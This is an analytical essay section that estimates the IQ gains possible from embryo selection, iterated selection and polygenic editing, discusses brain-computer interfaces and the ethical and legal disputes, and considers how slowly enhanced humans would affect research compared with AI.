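Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known projections in a 2014 paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos and found an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten. This matches the last column of the table, so they were in effect assuming a polygenic score that explains half of all variation in IQ. Even so, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

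Karavani and colleagues used a real genetic score, which explained 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men. They simulated embryos from the men's DNA and estimated that selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 3 points. Selecting from five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, would gain about 2.5. Their estimate is much lower than Shulman and Bostrom's, mainly because their score was much less accurate.

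These gains are averages, and any one child could differ greatly from them. Karavani and colleagues also studied 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five, as Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports. Genetic scores for height are considerably more accurate than those for IQ.

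Some embryos also fail to survive freezing, to implant or to develop, so parents often can't use the one with the highest score. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic score available in 2016 could add about 3 IQ points. The estimated gain falls to 0.4 and 0.7 points when it includes such losses in two groups of real patients.

Polygenic scores have improved since then. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, followed 10,000 white British children and found that a score explained 12 percent of the variation in cognitive ability by early adulthood. With that figure, the formula gives a gain of 5.7 points from ten embryos. *How to Make Superbabies* and the more sceptical *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* both put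 the gain at about 6 points, which the second describes as an upper bound. A gain of 6 points is about double the 2019 estimate and half the 2014 one.

But the 12 percent describes differences across a whole sample, and a score is worse at distinguishing siblings, including a couple's embryos. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by members of the 2019 team, explains that a score partly reflects ancestry and the home environment that parents create, which siblings share. If the score's effect among siblings were two-thirds as strong, the gain of 5.7 points would fall to 3.8. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* reports the same weakness in scores for breast cancer risk. Genetic scores for IQ also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry.

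### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought much larger gains might come from repeating selection before any child is born. The method, called iterated embryo selection, has four steps:

1. Choose several embryos with high scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
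4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

If each round added 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years. With a score that explains 12 percent of the variation, ten rounds would add 57 points. The real gains would be smaller because each round uses up some of the variation that selection depends on. Researchers build the scores from people's DNA, so the scores would also become less reliable as embryos became less like those people. Nobody knows how a brain would develop that far outside the normal range.

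Laboratories would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Gwern guesses that the process might cost between $1 million and $100 million, though many families could share the cost. The process also requires reliable control of every stage from stem cell to egg to embryo, which biologists don't yet have in humans. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, cited in *Iterated embryo selection*, is that the first birth from an egg or sperm made from stem cells will happen by 2033. Such a birth would show that step 2 can work once, but iterated selection would have to repeat the step many times without accumulating damage.

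### Editing many genes at once

Selection can only choose among the variants that parents or donors already have, while editing could add others. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) model what would happen if doctors could safely edit many variants in an embryo, which they think may become technically possible in about 30 years. In their model, ten edits reduce the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 percent to under 0.6 percent, and five edits lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

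These results don't carry over directly to intelligence, which Visscher and colleagues mention as a possible target but don't model. The cholesterol result depends on rare protective variants with large effects. Visscher and colleagues say most variants linked to complex traits shift them by less than about 1 percent of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. If an average embryo already carries one of the two possible favourable copies at each site, editing the other copy at 100 sites would raise IQ by up to about 15 points, a large gain that would depend on making all 100 edits correctly.

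Researchers often don't know which variants to edit to raise intelligence. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant can predict intelligence without affecting it. This hardly matters for embryo selection, because the selected embryo has the whole stretch of DNA, but editing the wrong variant achieves nothing. If half the edited variants have no effect on intelligence, the expected gain halves.

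Edits can also affect other traits. Carmi Lab notes that the genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with risks of anorexia and autism, and Visscher and colleagues warn that a large change in one trait could leave an embryo unable to survive. Editing tools also sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place, and each additional edit adds to that risk. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply published in *Nature*, argues that the technology has considerable risks and uncertain benefits. The objection is stronger for intelligence than for disease, because there are fewer large benefits to weigh against the risk.

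### Ethical and legal disputes

Supporters argue that parents may reasonably want to give their children better health or abilities, and that public funding could make the technology widely available. Critics fear a return of eugenics, the movement that led governments to sterilise people by force. They also worry that wealthy families would turn social advantages into biological ones. In Visscher and colleagues' model, editing increases inequality in disease risk until more than half the population has edited genomes. Ishii adds in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) that parents may form false expectations and treat children as products.

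Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable gene editing, according to Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*. A Chinese court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced the first births of gene-edited babies in 2018. Embryo selection is less restricted. It is legal in the United States, and Carmi Lab reported in 2019 that companies there were starting to sell related tests. British law at that time allowed screening only against serious disease. Ishii reports that parents can already buy tests meant to identify "intelligent" embryos, and suggests that governments consider a ban.

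Surveys have found that 13 to 28 percent of the public approve of testing embryos for intelligence. Attitudes could change, as they did towards IVF after the first IVF birth in 1978. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 percent of Indian respondents supported gene editing for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. If one country allowed it, others might follow for fear of falling behind.

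### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface could help an adult immediately, with no need to wait for a child to grow up. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the brain, and software translates the signals into text, speech or cursor movements. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a woman paralysed by motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak, though the software got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5 percent accuracy for another patient at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 160 in ordinary conversation.

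Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second. Its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. These devices restore a hugely valuable ability to people who can't speak or move. But none of these results exceeded what a healthy person can do with a voice or a hand, and they measure how quickly people can express a thought, not how well they think.

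*SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his reasons for doubting that brain interfaces will lead to superintelligence. Implants carry substantial health risks, and the eyes and ears already take in information very efficiently. A faster connection probably wouldn't help much because the brain's processing is probably the limit. One brain couldn't simply download knowledge from another, since each brain represents ideas in its own way.

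A brain implant could connect someone to a powerful AI system, but most of the added intelligence would come from the AI, so the combination would depend on computing power much as the AI would alone. Brain interfaces are therefore a poor example of greater-than-human intelligence that doesn't depend on computing power, unless they improve the brain's own thinking.

### Waiting for children to grow up

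A child born in 2026 would probably start research between 2046 and 2056. Laboratory methods could shorten selection, but children would still need 20 to 30 years to reach that point. Even if the Metaculus forecast is right, and iterated selection then takes only five years, the first births would come around 2038 and those children would start research between 2058 and 2068. If large-scale editing becomes possible around 2055, children born then would start between 2075 and 2085.

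This delay also slows any feedback loop. A commenter in *SRG 4* rewrites I. J. Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine. Such people could find better ways to enhance human intelligence, and their children would be more intelligent still. But at 25 years per round, three rounds would take 75 years, and AI could go through many rounds of improvement before the first enhanced child finished school.

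Enhanced people could still change the world gradually. Suppose exceptional researchers come from the 1 in 740 people with an IQ above 145. Raising the average IQ by 15 points would make them 17 times as common, and raising it by 30 points, 118 times. The table shows how the number of people above 145 would grow among those aged 25 to 65 if birth rates stayed constant. Gwern doubts that more than about 10 percent of Americans would ever use IVF, so the first three rows assume that share.

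| Average gain and share of births | 10 years after the first turn 25 | 40 years after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points, 10% of births | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 15 points, 10% of births | 1.4 times | 2.6 times |
| 30 points, 10% of births | 3.9 times | 13 times |
| 30 points, all births | 30 times | 118 times |

Present methods belong in the top row, where the change would be hard to notice. The bottom row could be transformative. If people with IQs above 145 eventually did most of the research, the growth in their number would exceed the increase in research effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse think would make technology advance ten times as fast. But sustaining that pace would take 40 percent more effort each year, and in the bottom row the number of such people grows by less than 5 percent a year over its last 30 years. Progress would therefore slow again unless later generations had much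 larger gains. Even the temporary speedup would require all parents to start using a technology in the same year, and that technology doesn't exist yet.

Counting people above a fixed level of ability doesn't show whether any of them is more able than every scientist in history. One such person might have an idea that a thousand ordinary geniuses would never have. But another commenter in *SRG 4* points out that even a person far more intelligent than von Neumann would need time to study each field and couldn't master them all. Unlike a brilliant AI researcher, which a company could copy overnight, a brilliant human can work in only one place at a time.

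There is weak historical evidence that higher test scores don't speed up economic growth by themselves. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, yet American incomes grew at a steady rate. The evidence is weak because the rise in scores may partly reflect better schooling and familiarity with tests, and because growth might have slowed without that rise. In models like Kremer's, more researchers can speed up growth, but those gains build up over generations.

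Enhanced researchers might have their largest effect by inventing something, such as AI, that can multiply faster than people. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, thought that iterated selection might speed up the development of AI and also help people make it safe. The enhancement itself would need little more than today's computers, but growing compute could matter again once the researchers had built AI.
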